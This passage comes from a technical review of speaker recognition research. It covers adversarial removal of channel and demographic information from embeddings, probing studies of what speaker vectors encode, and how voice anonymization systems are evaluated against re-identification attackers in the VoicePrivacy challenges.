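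Fang and colleagues didn't either. They compared short recordings in one codec with 54,133 speakers enrolled in the other, and counted how often the right speaker ranked first. Adding the adversary raised this rate from 69.5% to 76.4%, or about 17 more of the 246 test recordings. A network with the same extra layers but no adversary reached 69.1%, so the gain probably comes from the adversary.

Gains have been smaller when the nuisance is language. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* describes an adversary that was first trained to recognise languages with the rest of the network frozen, so that adversarial training didn't begin with an untrained classifier. Adding gradient reversal then lowered the development EER from 0.950% to 0.937%. The results on unseen languages don't isolate the effect of gradient reversal, because the systems compared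 also had different training data. The paper reports no probe retrained on the final voice vectors to test whether they still encoded language.

### Retraining the classifier

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) had already used such a probe on text. It trained encoders on Twitter messages. In one task, the encoder learned to predict whether a message had contained a happy or a sad emoji, while the adversary tried to predict the author's race. The data contained equal numbers of messages from the two racial groups, so guessing gives 50%. An automatic method assigned the race labels based on location and wording.

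After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same messages. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on a further 166,000 messages not used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary the figure had been 64.5%, so adversarial training removed a good part of the information but far from all of it. In three other combinations of task and attribute, the adversary's accuracy was again close to 50%, and the new classifier's was between 57.3% and 63.1%.

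The joint training itself is the most likely cause of the leakage, because the results rule out two other explanations. The adversary was not too small, since the new classifier was the same size. The encoder had not merely memorised how to clean its training messages, because new classifiers also recovered the attributes from those messages, with accuracies of 58.1% to 64.3% on held-out portions. Elazar and Goldberg suspected that rare words contributed, since the encoder gets few chances to adjust them, and the messages whose labels consistently leaked did contain rarer words.

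Stronger adversaries helped only partly. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the recovery of race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. Larger adversaries did not reduce the recovery of race, and with λ = 5 the emoji classifier stayed at chance.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the leakage carries over to new data. Barrett and colleagues repeated the experiments on gender and age and tested the new classifiers on writers who were absent from the training data. After adversarial training, accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, low but significantly above chance. When they applied the same classifiers to other collections, accuracy for gender was 52.6% on tweets by 100 newly chosen writers, 50.7% on another Twitter collection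 and 50% or less on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. Encoders trained without an adversary did hardly better there. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had relied on accidental patterns in one sample, and that such patterns would not bias the model's decisions elsewhere.

The reply weakens the claim about bias more than the claim about information. The failure of a tweet-trained classifier on blogs shows that one fixed rule did not transfer. Someone with a few thousand labelled blog posts could train a new classifier, which Barrett and colleagues did not try. Age was also an exception to the failure on blogs, at 55.1% after adversarial training and 50.6% without it. They did not test race, which had leaked most. Their advice is still sound. A retrained probe should be tested on speakers or authors who were not in its training data, because it may otherwise learn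 to recognise the people in the sample instead of the attribute.

Eight years after Elazar and Goldberg, some speech researchers still treat the adversary's failure as proof that the information has been removed. Menta (2026), in *LASE*, trained a speaker encoder against a classifier for English, Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, using eight synthetic voices. The classifier's loss stayed near ln 4, the value for giving each language a probability of one quarter. Menta infers from this, without a retrained probe, that the vectors contain no exploitable language information. But the loss was already near ln 4 during the first 200 of the 1,000 training steps, when λ was zero and the encoder was not yet under any pressure to hide the language. A classifier that had learned nothing would give the same curve.

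A second version, built on ECAPA-TDNN, behaved more like the example of the swapping phones. The classifier's loss swung between 0.4 and 2.5, so its predictions were sometimes good and sometimes confidently wrong. But the scores improved in both versions. With ECAPA-TDNN, a change of language lowered the typical cosine between two clips of one voice by 0.107 before training and by 0.027 after. In the version whose classifier stayed at chance, the drop shrank from 0.083 to 0.013. On eight new voices with Indian accents, however, that version's drop was 0.026, compared with 0.006 for the off-the-shelf system.

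*Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (2026) trains a network to predict the short responses, such as "mm-hm", that listeners give in a conversation, against an adversary trained to identify the listener among 146 people. The adversary's accuracy can fall towards chance while the listener's identity is still recoverable from the vectors, so the paper measures what is left with a new probe, trained on the frozen vectors after adversarial training ends.

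Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, also retrained their linear and nonlinear probes. They used gradient reversal to remove gender, age and accent together. As λ rose from 1 to 5, the accuracy of the linear gender probe fell from 85% to 67% and that of the nonlinear one from 78% to 70%, while the EER rose from 31% to 40%. The nonlinear probes for age and accent hardly changed at any setting. The gender accuracies are hard to interpret because 80% of the speakers were men, so always answering "male" would beat most of them. The rise in the EER is clearer evidence that the stronger settings made the embeddings worse at distinguishing speakers.

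### Separate vectors for speaker and nuisance

Joint factor analysis had represented the speaker and the channel with separate lists of numbers, and some neural systems returned to this idea. In *Disentangled speaker and nuisance attribute embedding for robust speaker verification*, Kang, Mun and colleagues (2020) trained a network that produces a speaker vector and a nuisance vector from the same recording. One classifier learns to identify the speaker from the speaker vector, and another learns to identify the device from the nuisance vector. The network is also trained to make each classifier uncertain when given the other vector, and to keep the two vectors uncorrelated.

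The test used strings of digits spoken into six handheld devices. With an x-vector network, the EER was 2.26% without removal, 5.87% with gradient reversal and 1.07% with the two vectors. Gradient reversal can therefore make verification much worse, at least with those settings. With an older kind of network, it lowered the EER slightly, from 10.72% to 10.37%. The two vectors lowered it to 8.43%.

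The evidence that the speaker vector no longer contained device information is weaker than the evidence from the error rates. The device classifier is trained only on the nuisance vector, so its uncertain predictions on the speaker vector don't show that a classifier trained on the speaker vector would fail. The correlation penalty compares only coordinates in the same position in the two vectors, so it could be zero even if the nuisance vector were a copy of the speaker vector with its coordinates reordered. Kang and colleagues also plotted the vectors of ten speakers in two dimensions, where the devices overlapped, but they did not train a new probe on the speaker vectors.

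*Robust Speaker Recognition Using Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (Peri, Pal and colleagues, 2019) splits x-vectors into two parts without any nuisance labels. The first part, of 128 numbers, is trained to identify the speaker. The second, of 32 numbers, is combined with a copy of the first part that has most of its values randomly removed, and the two are used to rebuild the original x-vector. Because the first part is unreliable for rebuilding, the second has to take up whatever else the x-vector contains. Two more networks learn to predict each part from the other, and the encoder learns to make those predictions fail.

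Over all microphones and noise conditions in the test, the EER fell from 10.30% to 9.07%. Most of the gain came from difficult conditions, but the EER rose from 3.34% to 3.99% close to the microphone without background noise. To see what the vectors contained, Peri and colleagues grouped them automatically and compared the groups with the true microphone positions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the agreement was 1.0 for x-vectors and 0.1 for the new speaker part.

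A few months later, members of the same group trained new classifiers instead. *An empirical analysis of information encoded in disentangled neural speaker representations* (Peri, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports how often these classifiers identified various attributes. The middle column shows results for x-vectors compressed to 128 numbers, as a control for size.

| Attribute | X-vectors | X-vectors, compressed | Speaker part after the split |
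|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | 91.0% | 83.3% | 57.4% |
| Background noise | 94.9% | 92.2% | 76.2% |
| Room | 99.8% | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| Language | 97.2% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Sentence spoken | 98.0% | 97.1% | 80.3% |
| Speaker | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98.5% |

The grouping had suggested that x-vectors contain almost no information about the microphone, yet a trained classifier identified the microphone 91% of the time on recordings from the same corpus. Automatic grouping finds only the attributes that dominate the distances between vectors, and in x-vectors the dominant attribute is the speaker. Two-dimensional plots, such as those of Kang and colleagues, have the same limitation.

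Peri and colleagues' method reduces channel factors, though they conclude that it can effectively remove them. A classifier could still identify the microphone more than half the time and the room almost always. About a quarter of the drop in its accuracy on the microphone came from the smaller size of the vector.

They then added artificial noise and echo to the data used to train the split. Verification improved again, but the amount of nuisance information in the vectors did not fall.

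## What probes still find in neural speaker vectors, 2017 to 2026

Most speaker vectors come from networks trained only to tell speakers apart. Since 2017, several groups have trained probes on those vectors to find out what else they contain. Peri and colleagues found information about rooms and microphones in vectors from a network meant to leave it out.

In 2017, Wang, Qian and Yu presented an early study of this kind, *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* They used recordings of 106 people who each read the same 30 sentences in nine sessions. They compared i-vectors with d-vectors, which average a network's output over all frames, and s-vectors, which come from the last step of a network that processes the frames in order. Their probe, which had a single hidden layer, identified the sentence almost every time from i-vectors and s-vectors and about 95% of the time from d-vectors, compared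 with 3.3% for guessing. It identified the speaker's gender more than 97% of the time from all three, and could also identify the handset.

When the researchers joined two utterances, the probe identified which came first almost perfectly from s-vectors, but it did poorly with i-vectors and no better than chance with d-vectors. These failures are to be expected, because averaging the frames discards their order.

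### Telling one speaker's sessions apart

Raj, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the Information Encoded in X-Vectors*, tested whether a probe could identify a recording's session. They took 2,484 recordings of short phrases by 62 speakers and made three altered copies of each, with added music, noise or background speech. They trained the probe on a random 90% of the resulting 9,936 recordings and tested it on the rest. With long vectors, the probe picked the right session out of 828 about 45% of the time for both i-vectors and x-vectors.

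Knowing the speaker narrows the choice of session, so the probe should be compared with a guesser who recognises every speaker and picks one of that speaker's sessions at random. For a speaker with *n* sessions, this guess is right with probability 1/*n*. If all sessions contain equally many recordings, that speaker accounts for *n*/828 of the data and so adds 1/828 to the overall accuracy. The 62 speakers together give 62/828, or 7.5%, compared with 0.12% for a blind guess. The probe was six times as accurate as the guesser who knows the speaker, so the vectors contain information that separates one speaker's sessions. Most of its errors named another session of the same speaker, so it had the speaker right in more than 70% of cases.

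It is less certain how much of this information concerns the channel. Raj and colleagues noticed that the sessions the probe confused had both similar acoustics and similar words. Because they split the recordings at random, nearly every test recording had another version of the same utterance in the training data, and a probe could match the two by voice and phrase. Probes trained on x-vectors could recognise the ten most common phrases, scoring up to 0.81 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

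The session labels are also a little doubtful. There are 828 of them, which is exactly a third of 2,484 and more than the 572 sessions that Raj and colleagues give for the whole collection. The labels may therefore mark sets of three recordings instead of recording occasions. With 572 sessions, knowing the speaker would give 10.8%, still far below 45%. The result is good evidence that the vectors hold information beyond identity, but an unknown share of that information comes from the words.

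### Augmentation as removal by example

Raj and colleagues also examined data augmentation, probably the most common way to make neural speaker vectors robust. Engineers add noise, music or simulated echo to copies of the training recordings and keep the speaker labels. The network then receives Anna's voice both in a quiet room and over music, and should output "Anna" both times. NAP and WCCN needed calls from each speaker under several conditions. Augmentation creates such recordings, but only for distortions that engineers can simulate.

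Unlike adversarial training, augmentation adds no penalty for keeping information about the noise in the vector. Suppose Anna's vector is (3, 0.5) in quiet and (3, −0.5) in noise, and Ben's is (−3, 0.5) in quiet and (−3, −0.5) in noise. A speaker classifier that uses only the first number identifies the speaker correctly in all four recordings, with equal confidence. Removing the second number would therefore do little to reduce the training loss, yet a probe can use that number to detect the noise every time.

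Raj and colleagues trained one x-vector network on about 1.1 million unaltered recordings, and another on the same recordings plus an altered copy of each. They then used a probe to predict from the vectors whether a test recording contained added music, noise, background speech or nothing. The probe was less accurate on vectors from the second network, which also verified speakers better. Raj and colleagues describe this as trading some noise information for speaker information, so the vectors became less sensitive to noise but still depended on it.

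*Study on Inter and Intra Speaker Variability in Speaker Recognition* (2024) argues that current networks already produce vectors that are robust to session changes because they are trained with margin losses. These losses require each vector to be closer to its own speaker's direction than to any other speaker's by a fixed margin, which draws a speaker's recordings together. That should shrink the 0.5 in the example and make the scores steadier, but the probe can still work because it uses only the sign.

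### When identity gives the answer away

Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-Related Tasks*, probed four kinds of neural vector. A probe did best at identifying which of 232 conversations a recording came from when it used vectors from a network called ResNetSE-34, with 86.2% accuracy. This may be weaker evidence than Raj's 45%, because the conversations probably had mostly different speakers, and if each voice occurs in only one conversation, knowing the speaker is enough to score 100%. Their result on words doesn't have this problem. From x-vectors of single spoken keywords, a probe picked the right word out of 20 in 93.5% of cases. The type of scene, such as drama or a video blog, was harder to identify, with accuracies below 40% for eleven types.

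Stan (2022), in *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures*, tested six publicly available networks on recordings of 46 people reading the same prompts, 18 in a studio and 28 at home. A decision tree predicted studio or home with scores between 0.87 and 0.95, on the same 0-to-1 measure. But nobody had recorded in both places, and the training and test sets included the same speakers, so the tree could have learned which voices belonged to the studio group. The scores suggest that it did, because they rose in almost the same order as the scores for identifying the speaker. Pyannote scored lowest on both speakers (0.76) and recording conditions (0.87), while TitaNet scored highest on speakers (0.90) and tied for highest on conditions (0.95).

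Stan's plots of individual speakers are better evidence. Most speakers recorded at least two sessions, which differed in background noise, distance from the microphone, speaking rhythm and vocal effort. Some speakers' vectors formed separate clusters that matched these sessions. Since each plot shows only one speaker, differences in identity between speakers can't explain the clusters.

A more general objection to probes is that a strong one may learn the attribute from its training labels instead of finding it in the vectors. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking for this with a control task, in which each distinct word gets a random label, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more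 selective than about equally accurate probes with hidden layers.

Control tasks assume that the representation contains nothing that helps with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this after its own probe scored 74.5% on random parts of speech, against 94.3% on real ones. If a vector identifies the word, any label attached to that word is easy to learn. Speaker vectors are built to identify the speaker, so any label that is constant for each speaker will also be easy to learn. A useful test of Stan's result would therefore be a control task that labels 18 randomly chosen speakers "studio" and the other 28 "home", then trains the same decision tree. If the tree scored about 0.9 again, the original figure would not be evidence that the vectors encode recording conditions.

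The remedy is to test on new speakers, as Barrett and colleagues did with new writers, because a probe cannot predict a random label for a speaker it has not seen. Liu, Yamagishi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Speaker and Spoof Embeddings via Probing*, did this with ECAPA-TDNN vectors. Their probe still identified gender more than 90% of the time but did poorly on age and accent. They caution that the speakers were all native English speakers and varied little in age. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) instead uses gradient reversal inside the probe to keep it from relying on who is speaking.

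When a probe is tested on speakers it wasn't trained on, its success is evidence that the information is there, however strong the probe is. If a vector is independent of an attribute, even a very large probe can predict the attribute only by luck. A simple probe tests only whether the information is in a form that later steps can easily use, so its failure doesn't show that the information has been removed. Checks on a removal should therefore include strong probes.

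### Present, used and harmful

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that a verification system uses it or that using it causes errors. *Beyond Decodability* (2026), which used probes to predict speaker identity from speech models, likewise claims only that the information is present. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence vectors can encode linguistic properties that the model's task doesn't need.

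A small example shows that session information can be present in a vector without affecting the score, and can affect the score without doing harm. Anna's vector is (1, 0, *c*) in one session and (1, 0, −*c*) in another, and Ben's is (0, 1, *c*) and (0, 1, −*c*). The sign of the third number identifies the session. With *c* = 0.2, cosine scoring uses this information, because two recordings of Anna score 1 within a session and 0.92 across sessions. This does no harm, since Anna and Ben never score above 0.04 with each other. It does harm when *c* exceeds 0.71, because Anna and Ben then score higher in the same session than Anna does across sessions. If the back end gives the third number no weight, the session doesn't affect the score for any value of *c*, but a probe can still read it from the vectors.

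Real systems are often closer to the case with *c* = 0.2. In *Dual-LoRA*, Shangguan, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a speaker encoder based on w2v-BERT 2.0, a large pre-trained speech model, and probed its vectors for language. The table lists some probe accuracies with the EERs of the same kinds of vector. The EERs come from VoxCeleb in the first two rows and from a multilingual test in the third. The first accuracy may partly reflect speaker identity.

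| Study | Vectors | Attribute | Probe accuracy | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNetSE-34 | Conversation, out of 232 | 86.2% | 1.49% |
| Zhao and colleagues | X-vectors | Word, out of 20 | 93.5% | 3.20% |
| Shangguan and colleagues | w2v-BERT 2.0 | Language | 72.7% | 1.25% |

Adversarial training lowered the language accuracy to 49.0% and the EER to 0.91%.

One can test whether a score uses an attribute by holding the system fixed and changing the pairs it compares. Shangguan and colleagues did this with the baseline system of the TidyVoice challenge. Its EER was 0.88% when same-speaker pairs shared a language and different-speaker pairs did not. The EER rose to 2.97% when all pairs shared a language, so a shared language had been raising the score. It reached 5.19% when different-speaker pairs shared a language and same-speaker pairs did not. Language information therefore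 reduces errors in some tests and increases them in others.

Heo, Nam and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Session Variability*, made deliberate use of the session information. They left a speaker encoder unchanged and trained a second network on its vectors. This network learned to give similar outputs for two clips of one speaker from the same video, and dissimilar outputs for clips from different videos. Comparing its outputs gives a session score, and the corrected score is

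speaker score − *w* × session score.

The subtraction compensates for similarity between two recordings that comes from a shared session. Heo and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine the two kinds of score. The table gives the EERs with ECAPA-TDNN vectors.

| Test pairs | Speaker score | Session score subtracted | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb | 0.77% | 0.75% | 0.71% |
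| NIST telephone speech, 10 seconds | 11.29% | 10.92% | 10.64% |
| VoxCeleb and NIST pairs together | 6.90% | 5.84% | 4.22% |
| Same speaker across sessions, different speakers within one | 2.17% | 2.02% | 1.98% |

Everything the second network used was already in the speaker vectors, so the information was present in every row. It did hardly any harm on VoxCeleb. It did much more when one threshold was used for both online video and telephone calls, where subtracting the session score removed 15% of the errors. The classifier removed 39%, but it may also have made better use of the speaker scores. The harm also depended on the encoder's training. With another encoder, whose training data had included telephone speech, the EER on the mixed pairs was 3.48% before any correction and 3.34% with the classifier.

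Information can also be present without visibly affecting the score. Liu and colleagues probed a network that detects synthetic speech and found that its vectors retained the speaker's gender, yet its scores had similar distributions for men and women. This does not prove that the network ignores gender. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may produce similar scores by using gender to correct for differences between male and female voices. To find out, researchers would need to change the gender information inside the network and observe the scores, as they do in ablation tests on language models.

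Gautam (2026), in *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents*, came closer to such a test by deleting part of the vector. On customer calls, speaker verification was as accurate with the first 92 of TitaNet's 192 numbers as with all of them. The EER was around 30%, because the clips lasted less than a second. Gautam inspected the other 100 numbers and judged that they mainly reflected attributes such as language and gender. Most of the callers were men who spoke Hindi, so those attributes could hardly help distinguish them, and Gautam expects that discarding the 100 numbers would probably reduce accuracy among more varied callers. But Gautam did not train probes on either set of numbers, and accuracy would also have stayed the same if the other 100 merely duplicated information in the first 92.

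## Removing the speaker instead of the channel, 2019 to 2026

Voice anonymization removes the speaker's identity instead of the channel. The recording has to keep the words and sometimes the emotion. A call centre, for example, may want another company to analyse its calls without learning who made them. Researchers still test the result with a speaker verification system, which they now call the attacker. Ideally, it does no better than chance, which means an EER of 50%.

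A badly trained verifier makes a channel compensation method look worse than it is, which gives researchers a reason to improve the verifier, but it makes an anonymization method look better than it is. Speech researchers therefore had to train new classifiers on the anonymized data to check whether the speaker information was gone, a test they had mostly skipped for channel information.

### Listed speakers and new speakers

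In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) wanted a phone to send a speech recogniser's internal features to a company's servers instead of the recording. They used gradient reversal to train the encoder that computes these features against an adversary trained to identify which of 251 speakers was talking.

They then ran two tests. In the first, they froze the encoder, trained the adversary for five more passes through the data, and measured how often it correctly identified the speaker of new sentences by the same 251 people. In the second, they trained an x-vector and PLDA system on the encoder's output and used it to verify speakers who were not in the training data.

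| Input to the attacker | Speaker named correctly | EER, new speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech features | 93.1% | 5.72% | – |
| Encoder without adversary | 46.3% | 23.07% | 10.9% |
| Encoder, adversary weight 0.5 | 6.4% | 21.97% | 12.5% |
| Encoder, adversary weight 2 | 2.5% | 19.56% | 12.5% |

The first test suggests that the speaker's identity had almost disappeared, since random guessing would be right 0.4% of the time. In the second, adversarial training made new speakers slightly easier to recognise, both among men and among women. The limited protection came from training the encoder to recognise words, which raised the equal error rate from 5.72% to 23.07% without any adversary.

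The tests can disagree because a classifier that names speakers from a list must have learned where each speaker's vectors lie, while a verifier only needs two recordings of one person to be more alike than recordings of two different people. The encoder can hide the differences among the 251 listed speakers while new speakers still differ in other ways. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too small or trained on too few speakers, and that it was never trained for verification.

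The two attackers also differed greatly in their training. The adversary learned from 27,535 recordings and resumed from its state at the end of adversarial training. The x-vector network was trained separately on 373,985 recordings, including copies with added noise and echo. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the disagreement came from the new speakers and how much from the stronger attacker. Training a new classifier from scratch to identify the 251 speakers would have helped to separate these two causes.

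Pierre Champion's thesis, *Anonymizing Speech*, also found that adversarial training had limitations in removing the speaker from features meant to contain only the words. Champion got much better privacy from vector quantization, which replaces each feature vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Suppose Anna's "ah" is (0.9, 0.3), Ben's is (1.1, −0.2), and the nearest entry to both is (1, 0). Both vectors become (1, 0), which removes the difference between them, but speakers can still differ in which entries they use and for how long. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) shows that accent survives anonymization and helps reveal who is speaking.

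### Three attackers for the same recordings

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of competitions that began in 2020, gave the field common data and attackers. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the organisers' main example system, B1, which splits a recording into an x-vector, the pitch, and features that represent the words. B1 then selects the 200 x-vectors least like the original from a pool of other speakers, averages a random 100 of them, and synthesises new speech from this average and the original pitch and words. The result should sound like a different person, called the pseudo-speaker.

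The attacker has an anonymized recording and some recordings of each suspect. *Design Choices for X-vector Based Speaker Anonymization* (2020) had already graded attackers by how much they know about the anonymization, and the challenge used three levels:

- The *ignorant* attacker doesn't know that anyone has altered the recording, and compares it with ordinary recordings of the suspects.
- The *lazy-informed* attacker has the anonymization system and first runs the suspects' recordings through it, without knowing which pseudo-speaker the user received.
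- The *semi-informed* attacker also anonymizes a large training set and retrains the verifier on it.

The table gives EERs for audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection, taken from *Supplementary material to the paper The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues, 2021). The EER was 4.39% without anonymization. B2 is a simpler example system that shifts the resonances of the voice, and the other four systems came from participants.

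| System | Ignorant | Lazy-informed | Semi-informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | 43.87% | 2.48% | 2.08% |
| B2 | 21.87% | 11.70% | 4.79% |
| B1 | 49.69% | 34.44% | 11.46% |
| S2 | 45.31% | 41.28% | 11.69% |
| M1 | 53.03% | 31.84% | 20.82% |
| O1 | 45.50% | 39.65% | 21.38% |

B1 looks perfect against the ignorant attacker but gives only modest protection against the semi-informed one. The first column shows only that a fixed probe fails, since the verifier had no prior exposure to anonymized speech, while the third shows the result of a retrained probe. S2 beats B1 by almost seven points against the lazy-informed attacker, but the two are practically tied once the verifier is retrained.

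K2 made speakers easier to recognise than in the original recordings if the attacker also used K2. It drew its pseudo-speakers from the small test set, and different people usually received clearly different new voices. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Any-to-any Speaker Attribute Perturbation for Asynchronous Voice Anonymization*, distinguish two goals that help explain this. De-identification means that the anonymized voice doesn't match the original. Unlinkability means that two anonymized recordings of one person don't match each other. A system that always gives Anna the same new voice de-identifies her recordings but leaves them linkable to each other.

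An EER above 50%, such as M1's 53.03%, means that scores tend to be lower for the same speaker than for different speakers. An attacker who reversed the decision rule would have an EER of 46.97%, so M1's privacy is not better than the 50% that counts as perfect. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) likewise warns that a value above 50% suggests success only until the attacker adapts the verifier.

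Some of the apparent protection comes from the synthesis alone. One team resynthesised the recordings with each speaker's own x-vector, so no identity was replaced. The ignorant attacker's EER still rose from 4.39% to about 24%. *Vocoder drift in x-vector-based speaker anonymization* (2023) examines a related effect, where the last stage of synthesis moves the voice away from the x-vector it was given. This drift contributes substantially to the measured protection, and an attacker can learn to reverse part of it.

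Human listeners were a poor guide to these differences. In tests with 47 native English speakers, all the anonymization systems made recordings sound less like the original speaker. K2 was among the three that did this best, although it offered no protection against either informed attacker. The listeners, like the ignorant attacker, compared anonymized recordings with original ones.

### The pseudo-speaker as a channel

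The semi-informed attacker is solving the problem of recognizing a speaker despite channel distortion, which speech engineers have worked on since the 1970s. The anonymization system acts as the channel, and the attacker trains a verifier to ignore its effect on the voice. As with NAP and WCCN, the channel has to vary within each speaker's training data, so the attacker needs recordings of each person anonymized with several pseudo-speakers.

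In 2020, the attacker's training set gave each person one pseudo-speaker. A verifier trained on such data can tell the speakers apart by their pseudo-speakers, just as an x-vector network can learn to recognise phones instead of people. *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore gave every training recording its own pseudo-speaker, so that the verifier had to rely on what remained of the original voice. B1's average EER over the test sets was then 11.81%, compared with 12.8% for the 2020 results averaged with the same weights. The attacker's gain was small, but it required no new knowledge about the system.

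Randomness in the anonymizer doesn't necessarily help either. For 2022, the organisers made B2 shift the resonances by a random amount for each speaker. On LibriSpeech recordings of men, the retrained attacker had an EER of 1.11%, the same as on unprotected speech. For women it was 7.12%, slightly below the unprotected 7.66%. B2 did protect speakers on some other recordings, with an EER of 16.92% for women in one test set.

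*The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) kept this approach but replaced the x-vector verifier with ECAPA-TDNN and cosine scoring. The attacker retrained the verifier on anonymized speech from 921 people. The four entry categories required an EER of at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Because participants trained the attacker on their own anonymized data, the organisers also checked for badly trained attackers, which would make systems seem more private than they were.

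### Stronger attackers

The 2022 and 2024 plans each describe their attacker as the strongest known at the time. In 2025, the organisers ran an Attacker Challenge, in which participants tried to recognise speakers in recordings anonymised by systems from the year before. The best entries lowered the EER by 25% to 44% relative to the organisers' attacker. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (Dufour, Magron and colleagues, 2026) concludes that earlier evaluations severely underestimated the risks.

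Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, tested two unchanged anonymization systems, B4 and B5, with the challenge's 2024 attacker and its 2026 attacker, which adds features from WavLM, a large pre-trained speech model. Both systems convert speech into a sequence of discrete codes, and B5 builds on Champion's vector quantization.

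| System | 2024 attacker | 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| B4 | 30.26% | 14.33% |
| B5 | 34.34% | 21.28% |

Both systems would have met the 30% requirement against the old attacker, but against the new one B5 meets only the 20% requirement and B4 only the 10% one. About half of B4's apparent protection came from the old attacker's weakness.

Panariello and colleagues take up an explanation that Panariello and others proposed in 2025, that a high EER can mean either that the anonymization removed the speaker or that the verifier is bad at finding what is left. The EER alone isn't enough to tell which. A bad verifier is easy to build by accident, because the people who build an anonymization system usually build the attack on it too. For example, they may weaken the attack by anonymizing the suspects' recordings with a different system from the one the user chose. *Evaluating voice anonymisation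 using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) likewise finds that estimates of privacy can depend as much on the verifier as on the anonymization.

The measured EER is therefore an upper bound on the real protection. An attacker with the same knowledge can use the tested verifier, so the best possible attack has an EER at least as low (counting any EER above 50% as 100% minus that value). Each improvement in the attack lowers the bound.

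Panariello and colleagues also tried to exploit the attacker's weakness. They added faint noise to the ordinary recordings that an attacker might collect from social media. The noise was designed to make the anonymization system turn these recordings into nearly unintelligible speech. With moderate noise, the 2026 attacker's EER on B4 rose from 14.33% to 44.51%. But the user's published anonymized recordings were unchanged, so they still contained just as much information about the speaker. When the attacker cleaned the collected recordings with a model trained on this kind of noise, almost all the added protection disappeared.

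### Average protection and individual risk

*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) raises a different objection to the EER. An average can look good while some people remain easy to identify. Dufour and colleagues tested this with 4,949 speakers. An attack succeeded if an anonymized recording matched its own speaker better than anyone else in a group of 21 to 22,024 people. They tested all 18 combinations of two anonymization systems, three attackers, and one, three or five recordings per speaker.

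The attack almost never succeeded for most speakers when it used one recording, but with five it succeeded for most speakers in all 55 attempts. The anonymization gave each recording a different pseudo-speaker, so averaging five vectors probably cancels much of the pseudo-speakers' effect and leaves what the recordings share. Joint factor analysis used the same idea when it averaged a speaker's calls to cancel the channel.

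For each combination, Dufour and colleagues listed the speakers whose success rates were in roughly the top quarter. Only five people were on all 18 lists, but 86.9% were on at least one, so a person who is safe from one attack may not be safe from another. But the lists were not random. When only the attacker changed, the speakers on both lists made up about 39% of those on either, compared with 14% for two unrelated lists of a quarter each. This comparison is rough because ties at a success rate of 100% make some lists longer.

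The 2020 challenge also measured individual risk, using a framework called ZEBRA. ZEBRA uses a likelihood ratio like the one PLDA computes, where 1 means no evidence either way. It reports the average strength of the evidence and the strongest evidence in any single comparison. For women's recordings from LibriSpeech, the semi-informed attacker's strongest evidence gave odds of about 9,500 to 1 without protection and 1,700 to 1 with B1. O1 raised the EER on these recordings to 26.28%, but one comparison still gave odds of about 490 to 1.

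### Zero evidence about one attribute

Some users may want to hide a single attribute, such as their sex, and keep the rest of their voice. In 2022, Paul-Gauthier Noé and colleagues proposed a way to do this for attributes with two values. Their goal is zero evidence, which means the likelihood ratio between the two values is 1 for every vector. This is the same condition as nonlinear guardedness.

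The method trains an invertible network to transform each vector into two parts. The first is the log-likelihood ratio, a single number that contains all the evidence about the attribute. The second contains everything else and should be independent of the attribute. Setting the first part to zero and running the network backwards gives a protected vector.

The earlier example of a coordinate with mean 0 on both phones, but a standard deviation of 1 on the desk phone and 3 on the mobile, shows how this works. For a value *x*, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the mobile is

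0.44*x*² − 1.10.

At *x* = 0 the odds are 3 to 1 for the desk phone, and at *x* = 3 they are about 18 to 1 for the mobile. The odds depend only on the size of *x*, and the sign is independent of the phone. The odds are even at 1.57 and −1.57, so the method replaces every positive value with 1.57 and every negative value with −1.57. Nobody can infer the phone from the result, but the sign is still available for other uses. LEACE would leave this coordinate unchanged, because its average is the same on both phones.

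In the example, the two distributions are known exactly, but with real voices the network has to learn them from a sample. Any error in its estimate can leave evidence that a better classifier finds. The method therefore has the right target for complete removal, but retrained probes are still needed to check whether it reaches that target.

### Linear removal from speech models

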